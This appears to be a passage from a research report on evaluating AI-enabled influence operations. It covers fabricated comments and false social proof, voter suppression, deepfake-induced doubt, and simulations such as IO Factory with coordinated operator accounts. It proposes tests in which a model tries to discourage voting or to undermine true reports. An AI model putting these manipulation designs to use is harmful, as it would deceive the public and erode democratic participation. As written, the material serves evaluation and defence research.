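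To limit these problems, researchers can choose issues on which people start near the middle of the scale, as Hackenburg and colleagues did for their first set of ten. They can also report how many people start at either end, and compare people's ranks as well as their average scores. In the one-week follow-up by Lira Luttges and colleagues, many warmth ratings were near zero, and there was no significant effect on average ratings, but there was a small effect when ranks were compared.

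**Regression to the mean** is the tendency of unusually high or low scores to be less extreme when measured again. Some people who rate a policy at 80 usually feel closer to 70 and happened to answer on an enthusiastic day. Suppose researchers select people who first answer around 80 or 20, and none of them talk to a chatbot. If the two groups average 75 and 25 a week later, the gap has still shrunk from 60 points to 50.

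A control group sorted the same way will show the same drift, so subtracting its change removes the error. Sorting people by party instead of by their first answer also avoids most of it. Measures of spread also need a control group. In *DeliberationBench*, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 points after conversations with AI. This rise was statistically significant compared with the same people's earlier answers, but not compared with the control group, who had talked about travel.

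**Treating all disagreement as harm** is a mistake. If a chatbot accurately explains that a road charge would cost commuters $1,000 a year and give residents cleaner air, the two groups may disagree more because they understand their interests better. A chatbot could also reduce disagreement by telling both sides the same lie. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's related objection to the Habermas Machine, that optimizing for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

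Less dislike is not always an improvement either. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, people who argued for their own side with a chatbot came to differ less in how they viewed the two parties, but their support for democratic norms fell compared with that of people who wrote essays.

A gap score therefore needs to be read alongside other measures. Researchers can check whether the model's claims were true and whether people understood the other side's position better afterward. Lira Luttges and colleagues measured this understanding by asking partisans to predict the other party's answers to six questions about the environment and comparing the predictions with the real answers. Researchers can also compare the results with deliberative polls. If informed citizens in those polls also move apart on an issue after hearing both sides, a similar change after a conversation with AI is weaker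 evidence of harm.

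## Testing for false social proof

The polarization scores are all based on people's own opinions and feelings. A test for false social proof also has to measure what people think others believe and what they do as a result.

### How ten comments can change a discussion

Suppose a local news site asks readers about a plan to close a street to cars. Twenty residents comment, ten for and ten against, which matches opinion in the town. Someone then adds ten fake comments in favor, which raises apparent support from 50 percent to 67 percent (20 of 30 comments).

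How far this moves a reader's estimate depends on what she already knows. If she has no other information, she might guess that two-thirds of the town is in favor. If she has already heard from 70 neighbors who were evenly divided, and gives each comment the same weight as a neighbor, her estimate rises only to 55 percent.

People's estimates of how many others share their view can affect whether they speak. According to the "spiral of silence" theory, people who think they are outnumbered say less, which makes their side look even smaller. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2026), in *Mapping the Spiral of Silence*, surveyed members of political communities on Reddit about their willingness to post on contentious topics. Of those who believed they were in the minority, 72.1 percent stayed silent, and they were half as likely to post as those who believed they were in the majority.

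Suppose the plan's opponents read the 30 comments, conclude that they are outnumbered and become half as likely to post. When the site runs a second article, ten supporters and only five opponents comment. Apparent support is again 67 percent, this time without any fabricated comments. People who read only the second discussion will also overestimate support, although nobody in town has changed their mind about the street.

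The survey doesn't prove that this would happen, because people who feel outnumbered may stay quiet for other reasons. In *Disentangling Participation in Online Political Discussions with a Collective Field Experiment*, 520 Americans discussed politics in private Reddit communities for four weeks. Those who found the discussions toxic, disrespectful or unconstructive were the most likely to post nothing. Rude fabricated comments could therefore silence people without changing their estimate of public opinion.

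Private opinions might change last, once the opponents decide that so many neighbors must have a point, or not at all. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026), 391 people gave their views on a subject such as universal basic income before and after reading three messages from peers, and the overall distribution of opinion barely changed. The study didn't fake a majority, but it shows that an attitude score may record little change after someone reads a few comments.

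### What to score

Researchers can measure the perceived norm by asking, "Out of 100 people in this town, how many support the plan?" A survey of the town gives the true number, so they can report the error in people's estimates as well as the shift. If true support is 50 percent, fabricated comments that move the average guess from 40 to 48 make it more accurate, but the same eight-point shift from 50 to 58 creates a false belief.

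*An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues, 2026) used a different question. Participants read other people's statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease, and chose the answer "this group would most likely agree with". In versions with only AI agents, asking for the agent's own opinion instead left opinions more varied at the end (a variance of 0.57, compared with 0.36), so the two questions are not interchangeable, at least for models.

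**Willingness to speak.** People may misjudge what they would say in public, so a better test gives them a real chance to comment where other participants will read it. Researchers can record whether they post and whether the post matches the opinion they gave privately beforehand.

**Sharing and choice.** Participants can share a comment, upvote it, sign a petition or take part in a group decision. Someone who still opposes the street closure might vote for it because she thinks the matter is settled.

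Researchers should also measure private attitudes, because otherwise they can't tell whether people changed their behavior without changing their minds. Asking people what others think may affect what they then say about their own views, so half of the participants should answer the questions about themselves first.

### Conformity, votes and fabricated comments

In the classic experiment on conformity, run by Solomon Asch in the 1950s, participants judged the lengths of lines, an easy task, after hearing other people answer. The others were working for Asch and sometimes all gave the same wrong answer. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, report that participants went along with the group in 37 percent of trials on average.

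Psychologists distinguish between *informational* influence, where people conform because they treat others' answers as evidence, and *normative* influence, where they conform because they want to fit in. A participant who gives the wrong answer to avoid standing out has changed her behavior but not her belief, so an attitude score taken in private would not reflect that change.

Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested social influence on a real news aggregator similar to Reddit. Over five months, they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Randomization was necessary because a comment with many positive votes might simply be good. *Social Influence Bias* (2013) reports that an artificial positive rating made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 percent, while users tended to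 correct artificial negative ratings. A test that used only positive or only negative ratings could therefore misjudge how easily a crowd is swayed.

Fabricated comments can distort readers' sense of what most people think. Zerback and Töpfl (2021), in *Forged Examples as Disinformation*, put forged reader comments below news items on three subjects, including the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. A few comments were enough to bias readers' perceptions of public opinion in the intended direction. They also tested three kinds of advance warning, but only one worked, and its effect was short-lived.

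The effect can extend beyond perceived norms. Zerback, Töpfl and Knöpfle (2020), in *The disconcerting potential of online disinformation*, exposed 2,353 people to pro-Russian comments and reported effects on participants' own opinions. *Power of the Crowd*, which draws on more than 170,000 observations, found that comments wrongly "correcting" a true news story can make readers doubt it. But comments contain arguments and claims as well as signalling that someone holds a view, so these results don't show how much of the effect came from the apparent number of supporters.

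Researchers have used simulations to study what happens when people keep reacting to each other. *Are social bots a real threat* (2019) models a highly polarized network in which people fall silent when they seem to be outnumbered. Bots making up 2–4 percent of the network could be enough to tip the apparent majority in two out of three cases, depending on the bots' position and how densely people were connected. Keijzer and Mäs, in *The strength of weak bots*, use another model to explain how bots with little direct contact with people can still spread falsehoods. These models show that a small fake minority could have a large effect, but not that it does, because the modelers chose the rules by which the simulated people fall silent or change their minds.

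### People in groups of AI agents

Since 2024, several experiments have put one person in a discussion with several AI agents. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) comes closest to isolating the effect of the number of agents. Its 93 participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The arguments were the same in every condition, presented either by a single agent or by a group of agents taking turns.

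Three agents that disagreed with a participant moved the participant's opinion toward theirs by an average of 0.51 points on a six-point scale. With a single disagreeing agent, participants moved 0.16 points away from the agent's opinion. Five agents did not shift opinions significantly more than one, but participants felt more pressure to agree. One compared the agents to a high school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". Participants did not report relying more on the agents' information when there were more agents, perhaps because they saw several AI agents as one source repeating itself.

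The researchers suggest that five agents pushed too hard and provoked resistance. That is possible, but with about 31 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of around 0.7 standard deviations or more, so the result can't establish that five agents persuade less than three do.

Agreement among AI advisers may matter more than their number. Tsuchiya and Baba had 260 people make predictions, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from one, three or five AIs. In the income task, people who got advice from three AIs switched to the majority's answer 84 percent of the time when all three agreed, but 44 percent when one dissented. Adding AIs did not reliably increase switching. However, the researchers did not assign agreement at random, so the AIs may have agreed more often on easy cases, where participants had better reason to switch.

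In *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) assigned 127 participants to chat with three GPT-4o-based agents that differed in how many opposed the participant. In one condition, all three did so throughout, and in another, only one did. In the third, one agent opposed the participant at first and the other two joined it later. On factual questions, participants opposed by all three agents throughout changed their opinions fastest and by the most. On questions of value, the differences were smaller and less consistent. When agents sounded repetitive or scripted, participants often suspected coordinated pressure and held on to their original view more firmly.

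Lee and Lee attribute the result to the agents' agreement rather than to what they said. But three opponents can also supply more opposing arguments than one, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) shows why the difference matters. In this study of moral dilemmas, a single AI that gave brief reasons had nearly as much influence as six people who gave none. Some of the 165 participants joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same unusual answers, while others heard those answers from recordings they believed were an AI. On a scale where lower scores mean more conformity, participants scored 1.12 with the actors, 1.23 with the AI that gave reasons, and 1.56 with an AI that gave only answers.

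Changing the share of AI agents in a group can also change the direction of their effect. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had groups of people and AI agents describe an abstract shape over 40 rounds, with a new random partner each time. Compared with all-human groups, final descriptions were 8 percent more alike when agents made up an eighth of the group, but 23 percent less alike when they made up a third. At three-quarters, agreement was high again, but people had adopted the agents' way of describing the shape, using words such as "triangle" and "square" instead of "rabbit" and "sit". Describing a shape is far removed from politics, and nobody had told the agents to push a view. Still, the result is a good reason to test several shares of fabricated voices instead of assuming that twice as many will have twice the effect.

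### Separating the voices from the arguments

A test of false social proof needs to vary the number of voices, and how independent they seem, without changing the arguments. In the street example, researchers could write ten comments in favor and use the same wording in every condition. They would randomly assign participants to one of four versions of the discussion on a closed test site. The results below are invented.

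| What participants read | Estimated support in the town | Own support |
|---|---|---|
| 20 genuine comments | 50% | 50% |
| The same 20, plus ten comments from one account | 53% | 52% |
| The same 20, plus those ten comments from ten accounts labeled as one campaign | 55% | 52% |
| The same 20, plus those ten comments from ten accounts that seem unrelated | 62% | 53% |

The extra arguments raise participants' estimate of the town's support by 3 points. Spreading the arguments over ten accounts adds 2 points, and making the accounts look independent adds another 7. Participants' own support rises by only 3 points, 2 of which come from the arguments. An ordinary persuasion test would measure that 3-point rise but not the 12-point error in participants' estimate of the town's support.

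A conversation with one chatbot resembles the second row of the table. The chatbot can make all ten arguments, and it can claim that most people agree, which is how some persuasion tests apply social pressure. But the participant still hears from only one source, so the test can't measure how she would respond if she seemed to meet ten separate supporters. Nobody else reads her reply, so the test also can't measure whether her silence misleads the next person.

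A test for false social proof must keep the amount of material constant while varying the number of apparent sources. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, did this in a simulation where 12 AI agents posted, voted and updated their opinions. After the opening round, each agent saw one hostile post and four ordinary ones per round, whether the hostile posts came from one account or four. Using four accounts had no reliable advantage over using one. The result is weak evidence about people, and the simulation only weakly imitated a crowd because the agents never saw more than one hostile post at a time. The four accounts also phrased the argument differently, so the wording changed along with the number of sources.

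After reading, participants should estimate how many different people wrote the comments. If they think one person wrote all ten, the comments failed to appear independent, and a small effect on perceived support would be unsurprising. To compare models, researchers could also have each one write up the same ten arguments as ten comments, include a set written by people, and see which set most distorts readers' estimates. A model could do well on this test and still be poor at arguing with one person.

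If estimates of support have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting the 7-point effect of apparent independence would take about 130 people in each group. Detecting the 1-point difference in participants' own support would take about 14,000 in each group, assuming a standard deviation of 30 points. A small study therefore can't show that private opinion stayed the same.

To find out whether the false impression spreads, researchers would need to show a second group of participants only what the first group wrote, with the fabricated comments removed. If the second group also overestimates support, the false impression has persisted without those comments. Gaubert and colleagues used a similar design, a chain in which each participant read the statements of earlier ones and left a revised statement for the next. They ran the all-human and mixed versions only once each, so chance could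 explain the differences between them. A proper test would compare many separate discussions, because everyone who reads the same one is affected by the same few comments.

The topic should be invented or minor, and researchers should tell participants afterward which comments were fake and what the town really thinks. Asking participants for the estimate again a week later would show whether the correction lasted.

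### Would people ignore an anonymous or labeled crowd?

Anonymous comments from strangers can change people's choices. Szymanski, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *An experimental study of the influence of anonymous information*, tested this with 242 Americans, who chose the best of four descriptions for each of ten inkblots and later repeated the task. In the second round, some of them read five anonymous comments favoring one description. Their odds of choosing that description, compared with those of people who read no comments, were 2.37 times as high when it was already the most popular and 4.34 times as high when it was the second most popular. When the comments favored the second most popular description, the top two swapped places for seven of the ten inkblots.

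Anonymity alone therefore does little to protect people who have no firm view. But an inkblot has no right answer, and nobody's identity depends on it. The comments also had less influence on people who were confident in their first choice, so the results may not carry over to subjects such as abortion or immigration. A test should include at least one subject on which people are already sure of their opinions. It should also distinguish confidence in one's own opinion from confidence about what others think, because someone can be certain that the street should stay open and have no idea how many neighbors agree.

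Telling people that the voices are artificial might weaken the effect further. In Oda, Makovi and colleagues' *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit* (2026), accounts that looked human or openly identified themselves as bots gave users awards for their posts. Recipients were more likely to reply to the apparent humans. Neither kind of award made people post more, and those who got a bot's award as a "lottery" prize posted less than users who got no award. That decrease could be due to chance, since the researchers did not correct for their many comparisons. A single award also isn't much like a crowd that shares an opinion.

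Other experiments suggest that knowing that AI is involved doesn't remove its influence. In *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 51 percent of participants in the group with a bot said they had interacted with one, compared with 22 percent in the control group. The bot still influenced what people believed and whom they followed, but it promoted accurate information, which may have made it easier to accept. In the shape-describing game, people at first resisted copying partners they took for AI, but gave in as more of the group used the same descriptions. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, the participants who felt pressure from five agents knew from the start that all five were AI.

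Disclosure may work better against informational influence than against normative influence. Someone who learns that ten comments came from one operator has good reason to stop counting them as ten opinions, but may still feel uncomfortable disagreeing with them in public. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that the comments are AI-written before they read them, others right afterward, and the rest only at the end of the study. A label could correct people's estimates of support without getting them to post, so the study would need to measure both.

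## Testing for disengagement and loss of trust

Not voting, not speaking, avoiding news and doubting true information are often all called disengagement, but tests should measure each one separately because any of them can happen without the others. For example, a person who keeps quiet because she feels outnumbered may still vote, read the news every morning and believe most of it.

| Outcome | Behavioral measure | Survey measure |
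|---|---|---|
| Not voting | Official turnout records, or votes in a small real decision | How likely people say they are to vote |
| Not speaking | Whether people post when they get the chance | How willing they say they are to give their view |
| Avoiding news | Visits to news sites in browsing records | How often they say they avoid the news |
| Doubting true information | How much money they will bet on a true report | How likely they think it is that the report is true |

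Survey answers can mislead, since many nonvoters say they voted. Behavior can mislead too, since someone may read less news just because she has a new job. In *Outlet- and Topic-Level Selective Avoidance Limit the Reach of Content*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues combined a national survey with records of online behavior, and examined avoidance of particular outlets separately from avoidance of a particular topic. This distinction matters when testing for disengagement, because a reader who swaps one newspaper for another hasn't given up on news.

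Withdrawal isn't always a loss. Schroeder and colleagues point out that people who move from public platforms to private groups may find better context and more safety there, though they may also see fewer opposing views.

### Two thousand missing votes

Suppose two groups of 100,000 people support rival candidates for mayor, and 60 percent of each group votes. The candidates tie at 60,000 votes each. If one group then receives messages about four-hour lines at polling places, and its turnout falls to 58 percent, its candidate loses 60,000 to 58,000.

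Nobody has changed their mind, so if the two groups rated the first candidate 80 and 20 out of 100 before the messages, they still do. The average attitude shift is zero, and the gap between the groups is still 60 points. A campaign would have to get 1,000 voters to switch sides to create the same margin by persuasion.

Evaluators also need to split turnout figures by group. Across all 200,000 people, turnout falls by only 1 point, from 60 to 59 percent. If it had fallen by 2 points in both groups, 4,000 fewer people would have voted, but the election would still be a tie.

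Researchers can't ethically try to stop people from voting in a real election, but they could hold a vote of their own. Participants would learn that $5,000 will go to whichever of two charities wins, and that voting takes five minutes. Before the vote, some would talk to a model instructed to convince them that voting isn't worth the trouble, and others would have a neutral chat. The researchers would record who voted and, separately, which charity each person preferred. They would need about 9,500 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in turnout from 60 to 58 percent.

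### Russian messages to Black Americans

The Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign included messages that discouraged voting. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* found that the agency targeted no group of Americans more than African Americans. Over 66 percent of its Facebook advertisements contained a term related to race, and it aimed its location-targeted advertisements mainly at cities with large Black communities.

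Renée DiResta, who led one of the analyses for the committee, testified that pages aimed at Black users carried messages such as "Don't Vote At All" and "Our Votes Don't Matter". Others promoted Green Party candidate Jill Stein, which could draw votes from Hillary Clinton without lowering turnout. Young Mie Kim, who studies digital advertising, found no comparable effort to keep conservatives from voting. According to CyberScoop's *Russian disinformation ops were bigger than we thought*, a second analysis for the committee found that the agency also encouraged Black voters to follow incorrect voting procedures.

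This is strong evidence of whom the agency targeted and good evidence of what it wanted, but it doesn't show that the agency kept anyone from voting. Facebook estimated that 11.4 million Americans saw at least one of the agency's advertisements. However, 56 percent of the views came after the election, and nobody saw about a quarter of the advertisements. The agency's unpaid posts reached far more people, but most were not about voting.

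Black turnout in a presidential election fell in 2016 for the first time in 20 years. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette noted that it was impossible to determine whether the Russian campaign was responsible. Another possible reason is that Barack Obama was no longer on the ballot.

### Do online messages lower turnout?

*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (Kim, Dahlke and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that such efforts might keep people from voting. In the six weeks before the 2016 election, volunteers used software that recorded the advertisements they saw. The researchers then looked up the volunteers in official voting records. This measures both exposure and voting more directly than the Twitter studies did.

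After statistical adjustment for 35 characteristics, including past voting, turnout was 65.89 percent among those who had seen a "voter suppression" advertisement and 67.75 percent among those who hadn't, a difference of 1.86 percentage points. A check using turnout in 2012, before anyone had seen the advertisements, showed no sign of a spurious effect.

But the result depends on the comparison group. Turnout was not significantly lower than among people who saw only other political advertisements, or among people who saw no political advertisements. Advertisers may also have targeted people who were already losing interest in the election and might have stayed home anyway. The suppression category is also broad. It includes advertisements for third-party candidates and attacks on a candidate from the viewer's own side, and the sponsors were any groups that had not reported their campaigning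 to the authorities, not only Russian ones.

Kim and colleagues say the difference amounts to about 4.7 million fewer votes nationally. That is roughly 1.9 percent of the 250 million Americans of voting age, so the figure would be right only if all of them had seen such an advertisement. Their estimate for the most heavily targeted group is also hard to accept as stated. Exposure was associated with 17.3 percentage points lower turnout among non-White people in mostly non-White counties of battleground states, but some of the subgroup estimates are imprecise. A separate figure of 14.2 points compares exposed members of this group with unexposed White people elsewhere, so it mixes any effect of the advertisements with differences in race and location.

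A randomized experiment points to much smaller effects. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen et al., 2023) studied an $8.9 million online campaign against Donald Trump in five battleground states in 2020. People in the treatment group received an average of 754 ads over eight months. Average turnout changed by −0.06 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people who leaned toward Joe Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned toward Trump. This 0.7-point difference was only just statistically significant, and the fall among Trump leaners could be due to chance.

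Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Russia's Facebook advertisements, which cost about $150,000, could not plausibly have changed turnout enough to affect the 2016 result. The comparison isn't exact, because the campaign they tested criticized a candidate and didn't tell anyone to stay home. An explicit call to boycott an election might be more effective, but it would have to be more than fifty times as effective to produce a 17-point drop.

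Other experiments suggest that online advertising rarely changes whether people vote or register to vote. The Cato Institute describes one in which researchers removed political advertisements from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds before the 2020 election. The researchers detected no effect on turnout or on how legitimate people thought the election was, and could rule out even fairly small effects. *Null Effects of Social Media Ads on Voter Registration* (2023) reports three trials of advertisements that encouraged people in under-registered groups to register. The advertisements reached many people and got a relatively high response, but registrations didn't rise.

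Distrust spread by a famous politician may matter more. After losing in 2020, Trump claimed that the election had been fraudulent, and two months later Georgia held a runoff for the US Senate. Fraga, Peskowitz and Szewczyk (2025) estimate in *Can Elite Allegations of Election Fraud Demobilize Supporters?* that turnout among his supporters fell by 1.7 percentage points relative to other voters. The decline was smaller in the 2022 runoff. Among 40,000 Georgia voters with Twitter accounts, those who liked or shared claims of fraud were also slightly less likely to vote in the 2021 runoff.

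Neither Georgia result comes from an experiment, and Trump's supporters may have had other reasons to stay home. Even if his claims were the cause, a president with constant news coverage has far more reach and credibility than a network of fake accounts. A covert campaign looks unlikely to cause a large fall in turnout across an electorate, but it might cause a small fall in one targeted group. AI might make such targeting cheaper, and Schroeder and colleagues warn that operators could use swarms for it.

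### Deepfakes and doubt

People can also become unsure what is true without believing anything false. In one experiment, 2,005 British adults watched part or all of a deepfake (an AI-made video) in which Obama appears to insult Trump. Two groups saw short clips that gave no explanation. A third saw the full video, which reveals that an actor supplies the voice. Everyone then answered whether Obama had ever called Trump by the name used in the video.

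The unexplained clips didn't fool more people. Between 15 and 17 percent in every group said yes. But 35 to 37 percent of those who saw the clips answered "I don't know", compared with 27.5 percent of those who saw the full video. A score that counted only false beliefs would not have shown this difference.

The evidence that this doubt reduced trust is much weaker. People who answered "I don't know" trusted news on social media less, but the researchers did not randomly assign uncertainty. The clips' estimated effect on trust through uncertainty was about 0.015 points on a four-step scale. Also, no group watched an unrelated video, so the clips may have created doubt, or the explanation may have removed it.

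PsyPost reports that, in an experiment with more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults, deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers realized the videos were fake. An ordinary attitude score would detect that harm, but not the uncertainty reported in the British study.

### Politicians who call true reports fake

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine scandal as fake. Researchers call the benefit to the politician the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments that tested for it with over 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real scandals, and some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story misinformation.

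Falsely denying a scandal raised support for the politician, including among people from the other party. In one experiment, according to Brookings, 44 percent of people who had only read about the scandal said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 percent of those who also read the false denial. The denials mostly failed when people had seen the scandal on video, and a fact-check could remove their benefit.

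People may have backed the politician because they doubted the story, or they may have believed it and rallied around the politician anyway. EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* explains that participants therefore answered separate questions about whether the story was true, whether they supported the politician and whether they trusted the media. General trust in the media did not fall, so a test that measured only that would have missed the politician's gain in support.

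### Do warnings make people doubt accurate news?

Honest warnings about fakes might have a similar side effect. Van Duyn and Collier found that tweets by prominent people about fake news reduced readers' trust in news. If the tweets made readers doubt accurate reports as well as false ones, the warnings caused some of the harm they were meant to prevent.

Warnings can also increase trust if they come with useful facts. *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility* (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025) examines two responses to false claims of election fraud in the United States and Brazil. One was a correction from a credible source who had something to lose by making it. The other, called prebunking, warned people to expect false claims and explained how officials keep elections secure. Both increased people's confidence in elections. Because the prebunking message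 combined a warning with an explanation, the study doesn't show that a warning alone would help. Confidence in elections is also different from trust in accurate news.

The effect of a general awareness of AI is less clear. Schroeder and colleagues predict growing distrust and warn that users may wrongly accuse real people of being bots, which would give anyone a way to discredit an opponent. But they also see signs of people responding by relying more on professional journalists. In the Reddit experiment, openly labeled bots received replies at a lower rate, which is some evidence on participation, but people can ignore a bot without withdrawing from conversations with other people.

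There is little evidence on any of these fears. *Measuring Changes Caused by Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Lai, Nimmo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 publications on how generative AI might harm the information people rely on. More than a fifth raised the possibility that generative AI would reduce trust in institutions. Only nine claimed to measure any impact, and all nine were one-off laboratory studies.

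### Scoring discernment alongside trust

A fall in trust can be a sign of good judgment. Someone who stops believing anonymous videos, but still believes well-sourced reports, is better informed than before. To separate this from cynicism, researchers can show people a mix of true and false reports and calculate:

*discernment = average belief in true reports − average belief in false reports*

Suppose participants have one of four experiences, then rate how likely each report is to be true, from 0 to 100, and how much they trust news in general. The results below are invented.

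| Experience | Belief in true reports | Belief in false reports | Discernment | General trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chat | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50 |
| Lesson on checking sources | 60 | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| Messages that all news is lies | 45 | 25 | 20 | 35 |
| Messages that dismiss particular true reports as fake | 45 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Measuring only general trust would make the lesson look harmful, although the lesson made people better at telling true reports from false ones. It would also miss the harm in the last row, where people trust news as much as before but believe fewer true reports. Measuring only discernment would miss the harm from the messages that all news is lies, because belief in true and false reports fell by the same 15 points.

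That third case is harmful outside the laboratory. If 95 of every 100 reports a person sees are true, she becomes too doubtful of 95 true reports while becoming more careful about 5 false ones. A test with equal numbers of true and false reports hides this harm, so researchers should publish the belief scores for true and false reports as well as the difference between them.

If the true reports are dull and the false ones are outrageous, people can score well by rejecting anything surprising. A better set would include surprising true reports, plausible false ones, and a balance of stories favorable to each political side. Researchers should also allow "I don't know" as an answer and count it separately, since the British deepfake study would have found little without it. Questions about trust should name the source, because losing trust in videos from strangers has different consequences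 from losing trust in election officials.

To test a model, researchers could have it write messages meant to make people doubt a set of true reports, and compare their effect with that of a neutral chat. Afterward, they would tell participants which reports were true, then repeat the questions a week later to check that the doubt had gone.

### Slow losses and harmful publicity

Trust may decline too slowly for a one-session test to detect. Suppose a campaign lowers people's trust in elections by 0.1 points out of 100 each week. If none of the loss fades, trust will be about 10 points lower after two years. If a tenth of the accumulated loss fades each week, the total loss levels off at about 1 point. A test would therefore need to measure how quickly trust recovers as well as how far it falls. It couldn't do this by measuring a single week, because detecting a 0.1-point change would take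 almost a million people in each group if trust scores have a standard deviation of 25 points.

Following the same people for years would reveal a decline, but not necessarily its cause. Lai and colleagues argue that researchers need baselines for both people's attitudes and the sources that shape them. If trust in elections falls while fabricated videos become more common, the videos may be responsible, but a disputed result or a corruption scandal may be too. Such losses also don't always build up. In Georgia, the fall in turnout among Trump's supporters had partly faded by the next runoff.

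Publicity about manipulation could itself contribute to disengagement and loss of trust. Someone who hears that foreign advertisements led to 4.7 million lost votes may conclude that the election was stolen, even though that number is based on the assumption that every adult saw an advertisement. But keeping operations secret could also reduce trust if people found out later, and it would prevent platforms and voters from responding.

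To test this, the experiment suggested earlier, which compares accurate and exaggerated reports of a foreign campaign, would need two additions. The first is a discernment score, to show whether readers became more careful or merely more doubtful. The second is a version of the accurate report that also includes how few people saw the campaign and how officials protect the vote. If that version did not lower trust but the exaggerated one did, researchers and journalists could continue to expose operations without adding to the harm.

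Studies of fakes can have the same side effect on a smaller scale. Participants who learn at the end that a video or a crowd of commenters was invented may trust the next genuine one less. Most studies measure trust before that disclosure, so they can't detect any loss that follows. Researchers could find out whether a study made its participants more cynical by asking them again afterward and comparing their answers with those of people who saw nothing fake.

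## Simulating a campaign with artificial users

Testing a whole campaign on the public would mean releasing hundreds of fake accounts among people who never agreed to take part. A simulation avoids this by replacing the public with a network of artificial users. Researchers give each user a personality, a starting opinion and a list of accounts to follow. They then add a group of coordinated fake accounts and let everyone post for a while. The software records which posts each user sees, and the researchers measure how opinions have changed by the end.

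### IO Factory

The largest of these simulations is *IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026). Its main runs had 10,000 "civilians", who stood in for the public, and 1,000 operators, who ran the campaign's accounts. A language model chose each account's actions and wrote its posts. A separate "manager" program sent the operators private instructions. The campaign went through ten phases, from studying the audience to spreading and adapting its messages.

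When a civilian comes across a post, a language model acting as a judge rates how persuasive the post is, which side it takes and how confident the judge is in that reading. A fixed formula then changes the civilian's opinion, which runs from 0 to 10:

*change in opinion = persuasiveness × trust in the source × civilian's own weight × repetition weight × update rate × direction × judge's confidence*

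The repetition weight shrinks each time a civilian sees a post again. Suppose a post scores 0.5 for persuasiveness, the civilian's trust in the source is 0.6, the judge's confidence is 0.8 and the update rate is 0.1. If the remaining terms are all 1, the civilian's opinion moves by 0.024 points.

Olejnik and colleagues tested two campaigns. One promoted trust in Russia and support for eating insects, and the other attacked trust in public institutions. They ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with one that had the same civilians but no operators. Compared with the runs without operators, trust in Russia and support for eating insects each rose by 0.13 points, and trust in public institutions fell by 0.34 points. About half of the civilians had some contact with an operator. The software also worked in a larger run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators.

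These effects are too consistent to be random variation between runs, but their consistency is not evidence that real people would respond the same way. Olejnik and colleagues state that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion.

### Three tactics in a network of 1,000

*Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) compares tactics in a simulation where programmed rules decide when users read, post or share, and a language model writes the text. The researchers varied the attackers' share of the 1,000 accounts from 0 to 45 percent and ran each setting five times.

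They used a language model, rather than a formula, to simulate how users' beliefs changed. Before the campaign and at four points during it, they gave the model a user's profile and the posts that user had read, then asked it five questions about whether the campaign's claim was true. They scored the change in the answers with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of answers match and increases the more they differ. Because this score doesn't show which way the answers moved, they also tracked average agreement.

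| Tactic and topic | Reach | Agreement with the targeted claim |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a new claim (immigration) | Low with few attackers; above 80% when attackers held 30% of accounts | Fell without the campaign; a few attackers slowed the fall, and many raised agreement |
| Amplify a popular claim (China, Europe and the US) | Usually above 80% at every attacker share | Rose without the campaign, which added little |
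| Reply against a popular claim (war in Ukraine) | Above 90% in four of five runs with 4% attackers | Rose without the campaign; fell with it at every attacker share |

Replying looks like the strongest tactic, but each tactic used a different topic, so the topic may explain part of the difference. A user also counts as reached after reading a single post, which makes the reach figures less impressive.

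In both simulations, attackers make up a much larger share of accounts than they would on a real platform. Even at the 4 percent setting, one account in 25 is an attacker, and in *IO Factory* it is one in 11. The Russian campaign of 2016 made up a far smaller share of the average American user's timeline.

### What a simulation adds to a persuasion score

A simulation can record several effects on a whole group, but each of them depends partly on the designer's choices.

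| Outcome | How a simulation can measure it | Choices that affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of users who see the campaign's posts | Who follows whom; how the feed ranks posts; number of fake accounts |
| Apparent majority | Share of posts in each user's feed that take the campaign's side | How often ordinary users post; how the feed ranks posts |
| Clustering of opinion | Spread of opinions; links between users who disagree | Belief rule; users' profiles; how the feed ranks posts |
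| Topics of discussion | Share of ordinary users' posts about the campaign's subject | Instructions to the language model |
| Belief change | A formula, or a language model's answers | Update rate; choice of model |

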